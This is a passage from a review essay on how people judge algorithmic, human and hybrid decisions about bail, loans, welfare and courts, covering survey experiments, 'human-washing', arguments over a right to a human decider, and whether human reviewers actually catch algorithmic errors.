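Decisions can also be accurate overall but unfair, if the errors fall mostly on one group. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tested how people weigh accuracy and fairness. About 9,000 Americans saw pairs of decision-makers and chose which one in each pair should decide on releasing defendants before trial or granting bank loans. Each decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, described by three performance figures. The first was the rate of crime among defendants or of default on loans, which the researchers used to measure efficiency. The other two were the false positive rates for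 white people and for minorities, and the gap between them measured unfairness. A false positive is someone wrongly treated as a risk, such as a defendant held in jail who would have committed no crime.

Participants cared most about efficiency and least about the gap between groups. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, which compared algorithms that ignore traits such as race with algorithms designed to affect groups equally. Support for the second type dropped sharply as its accuracy fell further below that of the first.

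People who give little weight to the gap in error rates between groups can still care about discrimination. Suppose one decider wrongly jails 10% of harmless white defendants and 20% of harmless minority defendants, while another wrongly jails 20% of both groups. The second has no gap, but it wrongly jails more white defendants and no fewer minority defendants. Someone who picks the first may care a great deal about minority defendants, whose error rate the experiment counted separately from the gap.

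The relative importance of the four measures hardly depended on whether the decider was a human or an algorithm. Bansak and Paulson conclude that people do not hold algorithms to fundamentally different standards of efficiency or fairness. People disagree much more about which kind of decider is likely to meet those standards.

### Safeguards and grounds

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), Waldman and Martin studied perceived legitimacy instead of choice. They asked 305 Americans to rate human decisions by public bodies and another 294 to rate decisions by a computer program. Each person read 30 short scenarios and rated how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate" on a scale from −100 to 100. The decisions concerned potholes, school funding, police patrols, publicly funded health services and parole. Between 10% and 50% of the decisions turned out to be wrong.

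The researchers also varied where the data came from and, for the program only, what safeguards existed. The table shows how much each feature changed the rating.

| What changed | Human decides | Program decides |
|---|---|---|
| Another 10 in every 100 decisions are wrong | −14.8 | −10.8 |
| Data come from people's online browsing, not from a purpose-made collection | −22.8 | −8.3 |
| The decision is about police patrols, not potholes | −2.5 | −7.5 |
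| The decision is about school funding, not potholes | −7.3 | −9.6 |
| The decision is about health services, not potholes | −12.0 | −13.3 |
| The decision is about parole, not potholes | −9.8 | −13.6 |
| No notice and no oversight, compared with notice only | – | −23.0 |
| A professional oversees the decision, compared with notice only | – | +11.1 |

Errors clearly mattered, and they counted against the program about as much for potholes as for parole. Safeguards also mattered a great deal. Compared with no safeguards, a professional overseer added about 34 points, as much as cutting the program's error rate by 32 percentage points. Some of that effect may itself be about errors, because readers may have assumed that the overseer would catch them. But that would not explain why merely telling citizens about the program added 23 points, since a notice doesn't correct errors. However, the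 version without safeguards explicitly stated that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, which may have made the organisation seem secretive or careless in general.

The overall averages were close, at −8.7 for human decisions and about −7 for the program's. A program without safeguards scored far lower, at −26.4, but comparing it with the human is not fair because readers learned that the program had no oversight, while the human scenarios did not mention oversight.

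The same researchers also studied companies' decisions in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022). They ran nine surveys before May 2021, each of 384 to 538 Americans. The decisions included which songs an app suggests, whom a grocery store hires and which claims an insurance company pays. When respondents knew only the type of decision and how it turned out, a bad outcome for the person concerned lowered the rating by 44 points.

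Outcomes had a large effect, but the grounds for the decision also mattered. Other surveys told readers that the company had based its decision partly on the person's race or on the day of the week. Favourable decisions had an average legitimacy rating of 33 when readers knew nothing about such grounds, but −34 when race had played a part. That was lower than the average of −4 for unfavourable decisions with no mention of race.

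An appeal helped most when the outcome was bad. Unfavourable decisions averaged −4 in a survey that mentioned no safeguards and 18 in another that mentioned the option to appeal to a review board. For favourable decisions, an appeal made almost no difference. This agrees with the Chinese experiments, in which accountability mattered more for losses than for gains. But unfavourable decisions involving race still averaged −33 even when people could appeal.

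One of the nine surveys described human decisions, and another described algorithmic ones with the same features. The results were strikingly similar.

| | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | −17.1 | −20.7 |
| Effect of a bad outcome | −12.9 | −15.2 |
| Effect of using the day of the week | −31.3 | −32.2 |
| Effect of using race | −40.3 | −42.4 |

The averages for humans and AI differ by less than four points on a 200-point scale. Readers of both surveys seem to have objected to the same things to about the same degree. However, these were company decisions, and two of the five types concerned only advertisements and music.

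### Whose mistakes cost more?

In Waldman and Martin's study of public bodies, an additional 10 wrong decisions in every 100 lowered readers' ratings of a human by 14.8 points and of a program by 10.8. If the human ratings fell in a straight line, readers rated the human slightly higher than the program when 10% of decisions were wrong (about 21 against 18) and clearly lower when half were wrong (about −38 against −26).

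*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found the opposite in an experiment about bank loans. Its 179 American participants saw ten loan applicants one at a time, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay, and then learned whether each had repaid. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others read that a statistical model had. In every version, four good borrowers were wrongly rejected. Two of the four were women in the unbiased version, and all four were women in the biased version.

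Before the first error, participants rated the analyst and the model about equally. Afterwards they rated the model as less fair than the analyst, by about a third of a standard deviation. Mok and colleagues then analyzed the two versions separately. In the biased version, fairness ratings fell significantly further for the model than for the analyst, by 0.43 standard deviations. In the unbiased version, the difference was not significant on any measure. Participants' comments showed the same contrast. Two people still described the analyst as fair after seeing that the only good borrowers the analyst rejected were women.

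Waldman and Martin did not test discrimination, so the disagreement could arise because people blame a human more for ordinary mistakes and a machine more for biased ones. Mok and colleagues' results do not really support this explanation, because even unbiased errors hurt the model's ratings somewhat more than the analyst's, by between 0.11 and 0.35 standard deviations depending on the question. With only about 45 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences of that size or establish that biased errors had a different effect from unbiased ones.

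It is also unclear how many participants could have noticed the bias at first. The applicants appeared in random order, so participants had seen an average of only one other applicant before the first error. At that point, participants in the biased version knew that a woman had lost out unfairly but had little evidence of a pattern.

How people learned about the errors probably matters more. Waldman and Martin's readers saw a statistic, such as 30% of decisions being wrong. Mok and colleagues' participants watched each mistake happen, and the mistakes were glaring. A borrower predicted to have only about a 5% chance of repaying would go on to repay. People may excuse an analyst's mistake as a lapse but expect a program to repeat it for every similar applicant. They have less reason to judge the two differently when they see a statistic, because they already know how often each is wrong.

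The two experiments also measured different things. One measured legitimacy, which is close to the right to decide, and a public official who is wrong half the time may seem to have lost that right. Mok and colleagues asked whether individual predictions were accurate, fair and understandable, and whether participants would in real life trust whoever made them. Their analyst worked for a bank and had no public authority.

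The difference Waldman and Martin found may come partly from the length of the scenarios. The scenarios about humans left out the sentence on safeguards, so readers had less to consider and may have paid more attention to the errors. Consistent with this explanation, the source of the data also had a much larger effect in the human scenarios, but the type of decision did not.

Neither result is a good basis for a general rule about whose errors people forgive. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, which was many times larger than either study, errors counted about equally against humans and algorithms. In Martin and Waldman's company surveys, using race also reduced the perceived legitimacy of human and algorithmic decisions almost equally. The hiring studies found that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does, but people can be less angry with a decider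 and still think its decision is just as illegitimate.

### When performance is equal

If people preferred humans only because they expected fewer mistakes, the preference should disappear once they learn that the human and the AI are equally accurate. Bambauer and Risch's results come closest to testing this. When price and speed were equal and participants knew neither error rate, 65% chose the human. The share was 60% when both error rates were low and 64% when both were high. Stating equal accuracy therefore reduced the human's lead over an even split by at most a third, from 15 percentage points to 10.

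Brookings gives a different impression, reporting that participants "essentially split their votes" when accuracy was equal. That result probably includes the cases in which the algorithm was cheaper or faster. If so, those advantages would have roughly offset the preference for a human.

People give up nothing by choosing the human when the two options are otherwise equal, so a 60% majority is weak evidence of how strongly they feel. Many would apparently give up the human for a modest saving. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes people who prefer a human even though the algorithm performs better from those with a "softer" preference, who have no clear evidence about which is better. Most of the people who switched because of price or accuracy would belong to the second group. The 39% who stayed with the human at a higher price look more like the first,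 though some of them had also read that the human was more accurate.

Average results do not show this division. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally split between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of settings. Many became more favourable to the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their view.

Bansak and Paulson's study suggests why some people's preferences don't change when they are told how well each decider performs. On average, participants preferred a human even when the experiment accounted for the stated performance of both deciders. But this preference came largely from those who believed that humans perform better in the real world. About as many believed that algorithms perform better, and they tended to prefer an algorithm, though slightly less strongly. We would expect people with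 an agent objection to want a human even if they thought the machine was better, so this pattern points towards beliefs about performance. Participants may have distrusted the figures or assumed that they left out something important.

However, the beliefs were not randomised, and the preference could have caused them. The slightly weaker preference among people who favoured algorithms would also fit a small objection to the agent not being human, which partly offset their confidence in the machine.

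When the human and the algorithm performed equally well in these experiments, results ranged from a negligible gap to a clear majority preferring the human. Respondents to the British welfare survey leaned slightly towards public servants, and most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose the algorithm. People also care about more than performance, since appeals, notice and the grounds for a decision all affected their judgements when they already knew the error rate or the outcome.

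People who object to an algorithm even when it is as accurate as a human may still be objecting to a lack of accountability. Bambauer and Risch offered a choice between a human and an algorithm but did not mention appeals. Horvath and colleagues stated whether an appeal was possible, but every system they offered included an algorithm. Bansak and Paulson varied only the type of decider and its results. An experiment that let people choose between a human and an algorithm with the same error rate, and gave them the same right to appeal either one's decisions, would come much closer to measuring only the objection that the decider is not human.

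## Does a human in the loop remove the objection?

Public bodies often use a hybrid procedure, in which an algorithm recommends or decides and a human can change the result. This seems to answer both objections, because a human has the final say and can be held accountable for the decision. But people who accept a hybrid procedure may be responding either to the human's involvement or to the accountability they expect a human to bring.

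### The hybrid court

The largest test is a study of hybrid courts that Chen and colleagues published in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in July 2026. Three of its five researchers had also run the robot-court experiments, in which an algorithm seemed less fair than a judge even when both held a hearing. In two new experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation but had final authority. Some participants had probably answered by February 2025, because Langenbach, one of the researchers, lists a manuscript with that date.

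Participants again rated the algorithm as less fair than the human. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal.

A seminar summary from ACLE (2025), the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, describes a version of the study with more than 4,800 observations. Participants read about one of five courts: one run entirely by an algorithm, two in which a judge worked without an algorithm, and two in which a judge had an algorithm's help. In each pair, one judge conducted a thorough review and the other a brief one. A brief review was enough to close the gap completely.

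The sample was large enough for this result to be informative. If the five groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for comparing any two would be roughly 0.09 standard deviations. The gap in the second robot-court experiment was about a third of a standard deviation, so the researchers would very probably have noticed if a gap half that size had remained after a brief review.

Two smaller studies had similar results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), Demir, Rose and colleagues told 264 people that a human, an AI system or both together had made a legal decision. Participants rated the AI judge significantly less fair than the human judge, both in its procedure and in how it treated people, but rated the hybrid much like the human. However, each group had fewer than 90 people, so the hybrid could have been almost 0.3 standard deviations worse without the researchers detecting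 it. Among 600 participants, Simmons (2018) found no difference in perceived fairness between a judge who decided bail alone and one who used a computer program.

### What a brief review supplies

A judge who studies a case may notice that the algorithm used the wrong criminal record, and can explain afterwards why the defendant is in jail, while one who only glances at the algorithm's recommendation may know little more than what it was. If people object to AI because they want mistakes caught and decisions explained, a thorough review should reassure them more than a brief one.

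Participants responded to whether a judge was involved, but not to how much the judge contributed. The most direct interpretation is that they give more credit for a human's presence than for the accountability the human provides. That looks like an agent objection, but one that is strangely easy to satisfy, since someone who believes a machine should not decide who goes to jail should also object to a judge who mostly copies the machine.

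On a rival interpretation, participants care about accountability but do not measure it by effort. A judge who signs an order after two minutes is just as responsible for it as one who spent all day on the file. The defendant knows whose decision to appeal, and reporters know whom to name if the decision turns out badly. In Bovens's terms, the judge's signature identifies the actor. The American experiments on blame support this interpretation, because participants gave no sign of excusing a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice.

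Participants may also have seen nothing wrong with a brief review. Most have never worked in a court, and someone who reads about only one kind of review can't compare it with another. They could have assumed that an experienced judge needs only a few minutes for an ordinary case and would take longer if something looked odd.

Researchers would have to vary human presence and human responsibility independently to separate their effects. In some versions of an algorithmic court, a judge would briefly review each recommendation and could change it, but the order would be unsigned and nobody could make the judge explain it. In others, no human would review the case before the order was issued, but a named judge would have to justify the order on request and could be disciplined for it. The table shows what each interpretation predicts, using an invented gap of 0.6 points between these courts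 and a judge who decides alone and is accountable for the result.

| Version | Gap if presence matters | Gap if responsibility matters |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, no review, nobody answers | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Algorithm, brief review, nobody answers | 0 | 0.6 |
| Algorithm, no review, named judge answers | 0.6 | 0 |
| Algorithm, brief review by a named judge who answers | 0 | 0 |
| Human alone, nobody answers | 0 | 0.6 |

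The last row matters because an objection about accountability should apply equally to a human. The researchers would also need to tell participants that every version corrects the same share of its mistakes, or participants might prefer the reviewer only because they expect fewer errors. The researchers would also have to ask participants who they thought could be made to explain the order, since many people will assume that a judge answers to somebody, regardless of what they read.

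### Policing, school places and refugees

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, two of the same researchers, had reached a different conclusion about the depth of review in an earlier experiment. For *Fair governance with humans and machines*, they asked 1,598 American workers on Mechanical Turk about three public tasks: predicting where violent crime will occur so that police can patrol there, admitting pupils to a school, and placing refugees where they are likely to find work. The researchers were presenting the project by 2021, so participants almost certainly answered before ChatGPT's release.

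Each participant read about all three tasks but only one procedure:

- **Human alone.** An official or a board analysed the material and decided.
- **Full review.** An algorithm made an assessment, and the human always carried out a separate analysis before deciding.
- **Occasional review.** The decision usually rested on the algorithm alone, and the human analysed only some cases.
- **Algorithm alone.** The algorithm decided, and no human could override it.

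The table gives the average fairness rating, from 1 to 7.

| Task | Human alone | Full review | Occasional review | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

Averaged over the three tasks, occasional review scored about as well as a human alone, much as brief review did in the hybrid court. But participants still cared how much the human did. Full review scored 0.36 points higher than occasional review, a larger difference than the 0.25 points between the algorithm and the human. For school admissions, occasional review scored significantly lower than the human board and closed only about a third of the gap between the algorithm and the board.

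Both studies can be right if people care more about whether somebody looks at each case than about how long that person takes. A judge who briefly reviews a case has at least seen the defendant's file. Under occasional review, most pupils would be admitted or turned away without anyone on the board considering them. This would fit the evidence that people doubt that machines pay attention to individuals. However, the full-review version also included two separate analyses, unlike a judge's brief review, so its higher score may have come from the second analysis.

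Participants' beliefs about accuracy support that last possibility. They expected full review to be the most accurate procedure (5.20 on a seven-point scale) and rated the human alone (4.90) and the algorithm alone (4.83) about equally. Adjusting for these beliefs shrank full review's advantage over the human, which was no longer clearly significant (p = 0.063). Occasional review fell slightly behind the human, although this result was also uncertain (p = 0.067). It may have appeared equal to the human before this adjustment because a gain from the algorithm's help offset a loss from the human's absence.

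Accuracy did not explain why the algorithm alone did worst, since adjusting for it barely changed the algorithm's disadvantage. This gives some support to an agent objection. But participants had also read that no human could override the algorithm, so the 0.25-point disadvantage includes any objection to a decision that nobody can reverse. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach acknowledge that in every version with a human, that person could change the result.

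In policing, participants rated the officer and the algorithm as equally fair, but rated the two together half a point higher than either alone. A preference for humans cannot explain this, because the officer alone scored no higher than the algorithm. People may have wanted the algorithm to limit the officer's prejudices and the officer to catch the algorithm's mistakes. The researchers suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers.

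### Deciding with advice or checking afterwards

Human involvement does not always raise fairness ratings. In the study of Kim's refused loan, an employee who checked the algorithm's less confident decisions made no detectable difference. Ruotong Wang and colleagues had also found no significant benefit from a human who supervised every decision.

In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) think the human's role explains this. In the earlier studies the algorithm made the decision and a person supervised it, whereas in their experiment the algorithm only advised and a person decided.

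Researchers showed 223 people from richer countries a city's plan for finding illegal holiday rentals. They registered the experiment in late 2023, so participants had probably heard of ChatGPT. In the hybrid version, an AI system flagged suspicious homes, and an official reviewed its output before deciding whether to send the owner a warning. In the automated version, the system's result led directly to a warning. The researchers also varied whether the system used fixed rules or estimated a probability, and whether its data came from public records or from doorbell and street cameras.

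Participants rated the hybrid 1.25 points fairer than the automated version on a seven-point scale. They also rated it more able, more honest and principled, and better disposed towards owners. Both versions scored below the midpoint for goodwill on a scale from −3 to 3, the hybrid at −0.49 and the automated version at −1.68.

This effect is more than twice the 0.56-point difference between full review and the algorithm alone in the experiment on policing, schools and refugees. The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Participants answered 17 questions about the decision-maker's ability, goodwill and integrity before they rated fairness, so those who read about the automated version had already spent several minutes considering whether a computer cared about homeowners.

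A mediation analysis linked the fairness effect to perceived ability and, separately, to perceived integrity. Each accounted for about the whole effect (1.40 points for ability and 1.23 for integrity), so the two must overlap heavily. Participants may have formed one general impression of the decision-maker and expressed it in all their answers. Goodwill did not predict fairness once the researchers controlled for ability and integrity, which is surprising if people want a human mainly for kindness.

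The interviews before the experiment give a better idea of what people want the official to do. They were with the same 21 landlords who had described what they would need to appeal. Eight thought officials could correct the AI system's errors, and six complained that an AI system could not consider context or let them argue. One wanted owners to have "a chance to at least defend and argue" their case. Only three wanted to know about the people who had built the system or defined its training data.

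In the experiment, the official's presence mattered much more than the system's methods. Neither the type of model nor the use of camera footage of people's front doors significantly changed how principled participants thought the decision-maker was, though the study could have missed a small effect.

Yurrita and colleagues did not test officials working without AI, so their results do not show whether the hybrid closed the human-AI fairness gap. The results do help explain why a brief review was enough in the hybrid court, where the algorithm also advised and a human formally decided. People may accept a human who spends little time on a decision more readily than one who watches a machine decide. Wang and colleagues' job seekers showed a similar preference. Having a human decide after AI suggestions attracted them almost twice as much as having a human re-review a rejection.

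Changing the human's role can have little effect on outcomes. An official who approves 99 out of 100 AI recommendations and a supervisor who overrules one AI decision in 100 produce the same results. If people rate the first arrangement as much fairer, they are responding to who holds the authority. They could have a good reason to care about that, because the official cannot say that the AI made the decision. Or they may simply expect an official who has to decide each case to pay closer attention than a supervisor who only watches for problems.

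### When people expect little of the human

Chen and colleagues report that, in the hybrid-court experiments, a human in the loop closed the gap completely for White participants and for conservatives, but only partly for Black liberals. In the version of the study that ACLE summarised, Black participants also saw a significantly smaller difference between the human and robot courts than White participants did.

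The smaller gap is easy to understand if Black participants had less confidence in human judges, because replacing a judge with an algorithm would then reduce perceived fairness less. It is harder to explain why adding a judge to the algorithm did not fully close the gap for Black liberals. They may have suspected that the algorithm was biased and doubted that a judge would correct it. Some evidence supports that doubt. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found in 2019 that people making bail predictions were more likely to depart from an algorithm's advice in ways that hurt Black defendants and helped White ones.

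This explanation is tentative. Estimates for Black liberals are less precise because they are a subgroup of a subgroup. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Black participants rated the procedures as fairer and more accurate than other participants did, even when the algorithm decided alone. That sample was far from representative, since 63% were men and more than three-quarters reported a college or professional degree, but the result does not suggest a general distrust of algorithms among Black Americans.

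In China, human involvement made an automated decision seem less reasonable. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper, examines the Health Code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of people's Covid risk with intervention by officials. Respondents considered a case in which they were ordered to quarantine despite being confident that they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the decision reasonable if officials had taken part in the final determination than if a big-data model had made it alone. This remained true after the researchers adjusted for trust in local and central government.

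Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration, which limits access to services in cities, were especially likely to see the fully automated decision as more legitimate. Communist Party members tended to see human involvement as more legitimate. According to the paper, this is because disadvantaged groups expect officials to use their discretion against them, while party members have connections that help them benefit from it.

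The paper attributes the contrast with Western studies to authoritarian rule, but another possible explanation is that respondents knew the decision was wrong. An algorithm that misclassifies someone may have had bad data, whereas an official who looks at the case and still orders quarantine has either missed the mistake or ignored it. Human review could seem worse for the same reason in a democracy. A Robodebt victim might well have been angrier to learn that an officer had read the file and approved the false debt. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by describing the same obvious error, with and without human review, to people in democracies and in authoritarian states.

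The Chinese result is also relevant to the two interpretations of the hybrid court. If people valued a human's presence for its own sake, Chinese respondents should have valued it too. If they value a human because they assume the human will have to answer for the decision, it makes sense that the benefit disappears where an official answers to superiors and not to the person in quarantine. But people who expect officials to treat them badly would react the same way, and such expectations probably differ between groups more than beliefs about accountability do. This simpler explanation also fits the American policing result.

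Either way, the findings count against a strong agent objection, because someone who rejects machines for not being human should prefer human involvement even when the human is a police officer or a Chinese quarantine official.

### Using the system instead of reading about it

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who read a short description and answered questions. *Balancing Automation and Discretion* (Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues, 2026) instead had 43 people use a self-service kiosk for two tasks, renewing an identity card and applying for social housing. The study used the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person operates a system that participants believe is working by itself. Participants encountered AI deciding alone, AI deciding under human supervision, or a human deciding with AI advice.

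Those roles might explain the conflicting results of earlier studies, but the ratings showed no significant effects. Aljuneidi and colleagues take this as a sign of the limits of standard measures. The small sample is a simpler explanation. With about 14 people in each group, the researchers were likely to detect a difference only if it exceeded one standard deviation, about three times the gap in the second robot-court experiment. Their null result is therefore compatible with all the larger studies' findings.

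In the interviews, participants valued human involvement and wanted it to be meaningful, not symbolic. They asked for a conversation before the decision, so that the system would take their circumstances into account, and another afterwards to help them appeal it. These are requests for a hearing and a way to contest the decision, and a person who signs the result without ever speaking to the applicant would provide neither.

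The interview findings seem to contradict the court experiments, in which a brief review worked as well as a thorough one. The difference may come from what the researchers asked people to do. People who discuss oversight with an interviewer have time to think about its purpose, and few would say they wanted a human whose role was only symbolic. People who read about a court and rate it may notice that there is a judge without thinking about what the judge does. The interviews are a better guide to what people want on reflection, while the ratings may be a better guide to how they react to a government announcement.

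Experience with a real system would not necessarily help people tell the two kinds of oversight apart. An applicant for social housing usually sees a letter with an official's name on it, and cannot tell whether that official spent an hour on the application or ten seconds. Participants in the court experiments were told how thorough the review was, and it still did not affect their ratings.

### Human-washing

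Chen and colleagues warn that this insensitivity creates a risk of human-washing, which means using nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look acceptable. It requires an algorithm with a serious fault and a reviewer who is unlikely to correct it. Even an honest reviewer may miss the fault because they have too many cases or too little information.

If the public finds a two-minute human review as fair as an hour-long one, an agency that cares mainly about its reputation has little reason to pay for the longer one. Australia's government planned about 783,000 Robodebt interventions for 2016–17. If an officer works 1,600 hours a year, spending an hour on each intervention would take about 490 officers, and spending two minutes on each would take about 16. Two minutes would be enough to check the name on a letter, but probably not to find out that a student had earned the money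 before claiming benefits.

A legal requirement for human involvement may not prevent cursory review. Yurrita and colleagues describe human intervention under European data protection law as input from someone with the competence and authority to change the algorithm's output. A judge who only glances at a recommendation has both, but lacks the time to examine it and perhaps any reason to doubt the algorithm.

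Human-washing can also protect an organisation when somebody challenges its system. UnitedHealth defends nH Predict by saying that human reviewers made every coverage decision. That may be true, and the reviews may have been careful. But the court experiments suggest that many people would be reassured by this without asking how long reviewers spent on each case or how often they disagreed with the tool.

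People may rate hybrid procedures highly because they believe a responsible person will catch mistakes. If so, the ratings are only as well founded as that belief. In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that overseers were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI system as from a fair one.

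## What oversight would people accept, and would it work?

Surveys and experiments can show which safeguards people want from AI authority, but not whether a government should provide them. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at identifying defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to having people decide where to look, and it found defective pipes far less often. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, gives this as an example of public anxiety about machine decisions. Deferring to that anxiety harmed the households whose defective pipes stayed in the ground.

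### Should designers defer to an objection to machines?

Huq, an American law professor, asks whether people facing a benefit decision or a coercive measure should have a general right to a human decider. He examines four arguments for such a right and rejects them all.

The simplest argument concerns accuracy. American courts guarantee only a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low, not a correct decision. Huq expects machine-learning tools to make fewer errors than people in many cases where either could do the task, so insisting on a human would often make decisions worse.

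People may also have an interest in taking part in decisions about them, whatever the result. Huq replies that a criminal defendant usually takes part through a lawyer, and may find court procedure as baffling as any algorithm. He also does not accept that a human decision-maker automatically shows more respect. A welfare claimant may have to describe her troubles to a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and might find a machine less humiliating.

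He is also not persuaded by the complaint that machines judge people by statistics about others, because human officials do not always have evidence about the individual. He has more sympathy with the argument that machine decisions give governments and large companies too much power, but he doubts that scattered individuals can correct this by each demanding a human decision.

Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, made by a system that meets ordinary industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data. He would still exclude machines from decisions where there is too little data, where nobody can measure what the system should predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. He based the ethical restriction on what machines could do in 2020, so it would lapse if they became able to handle ethical questions well. The Regulatory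 Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds that people who now want human decisions may eventually call for AI ones.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) defends human deciders on grounds that would apply even if a machine were perfectly accurate. Susienka argues that a person sentenced to life in prison or refused life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who understands what it will mean for them and takes responsibility for it. On this account, a machine cannot do this because it is not conscious of itself and does not share human vulnerability.

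Tasioulas (2024) argues in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that a judge commits herself to a decision in a particular case and can answer for it to the person concerned. The officials who choose an AI system can answer for that choice, but he considers this a more distant responsibility, owed to everyone the system affects. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors.

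Both arguments are agent objections. They also require a lot of the human, because an official with two minutes for each file can hardly take moral responsibility for the decision. Anyone persuaded by Susienka or Tasioulas should therefore want the human to have enough time and the freedom to decide differently from the AI.

The two sides partly agree. Huq rejects only a general right, and Susienka defends a right only in some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to decide which ones. Tasioulas accepts that answerability and similar values do not rule out AI judges in every context. Shany (2023) studied how advocates have justified new human rights, and lists broad political support alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem. Public opposition to machines can therefore help justify such a right, but is not enough on its own.

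An objection to machine decisions arguably counts most when the people who object also bear the consequences. A claimant who would rather wait eight weeks for an official's answer than two for a machine's gives up mainly her own time, and an agency with enough staff can let her choose. In Flint, by contrast, some households bore the consequences of other people's preference.

### Should machines meet a higher standard of transparency?

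Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand more explanation from algorithms than from humans. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) think this is a mistake that regulators risk making too. Human decision-makers often cannot tell what moved them, and the reasons they give may be rationalisations. Zerilli and colleagues would require the same kind of justification for human and algorithmic decisions, in everyday terms of aims and beliefs, without an account of the software's inner workings.

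Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is less dangerous than AI opacity. Human minds work in broadly similar ways, so their prejudices are at least predictable. AI systems vary widely and change quickly, and may discriminate in new ways. But Hill would be just as wary of humans whose minds were that varied and unpredictable, so this is not an agent objection.

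But an everyday reason can hide a faulty method. "You earned more than you declared" would not have revealed that a Robodebt demand was based on averaged income, whether software or an officer had done the averaging. That is a reason to require information about the method from both humans and software. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) similarly argues that an opaque decision rule can threaten people's autonomy whether a human or an AI system applies it.

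The philosophers Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their criticism has less force when someone needs the explanation to challenge a decision, because without it they may not know what to challenge.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

People can accept a safeguard that doesn't protect anyone. A judge's brief review satisfied participants in the hybrid-court experiments, but the experiments did not test whether the judge would have caught an error.

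In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, while others required human discretion or "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the policies rely on people to oversee algorithms, which research shows they do badly. Worse, he argued, the promise of oversight helps agencies justify adopting faulty algorithms. He proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then to submit their case for public approval.

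Some arithmetic shows why review can fail even when reviewers catch many errors. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions but mistakenly overturns a share *m* of the right ones. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)m

which is lower than *e* only if *m* is less than ec/(1 − e). If the system gets 10% of decisions wrong and the reviewer corrects half of them, review reduces errors only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 5.6% of the right decisions. If the system gets 1% wrong, the limit is 0.5%. The more accurate the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it.

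Experiments fit this pattern. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 of them and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the human was more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

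Reviewers can go wrong by deferring too much or too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score. As a result, their decisions were no more accurate than without it, and in some conditions the racial disparity in those decisions widened. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Kentucky judges, by contrast, followed a risk tool's recommendations more closely at first, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

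Review procedures can also discourage disagreement. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee would sign the draft if they agreed with it, or revise it if they disagreed, and the department would then investigate any discrepancy. Those investigations could reveal faults in the tool, but they also give a busy referee a reason to sign, because only disagreeing invites scrutiny.

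Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Giving someone the responsibility without the power creates only an illusion of control. The paper also recommends several layers of oversight. One person might check individual results, while others look for patterns across many cases and others enforce the rules. Someone looking for patterns in Robodebt, for example, could have spotted the problem from its repeated defeats at the tribunal, without opening individual claimants' files.

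The evidence on reviewers comes mostly from artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. Officials with the full case file and years of experience might do better than participants in an experiment, though a heavy caseload could cancel this advantage. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging AI output that they knew was usually but not always correct, and concludes that it is hard to give them useful assistance.

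### What the law requires

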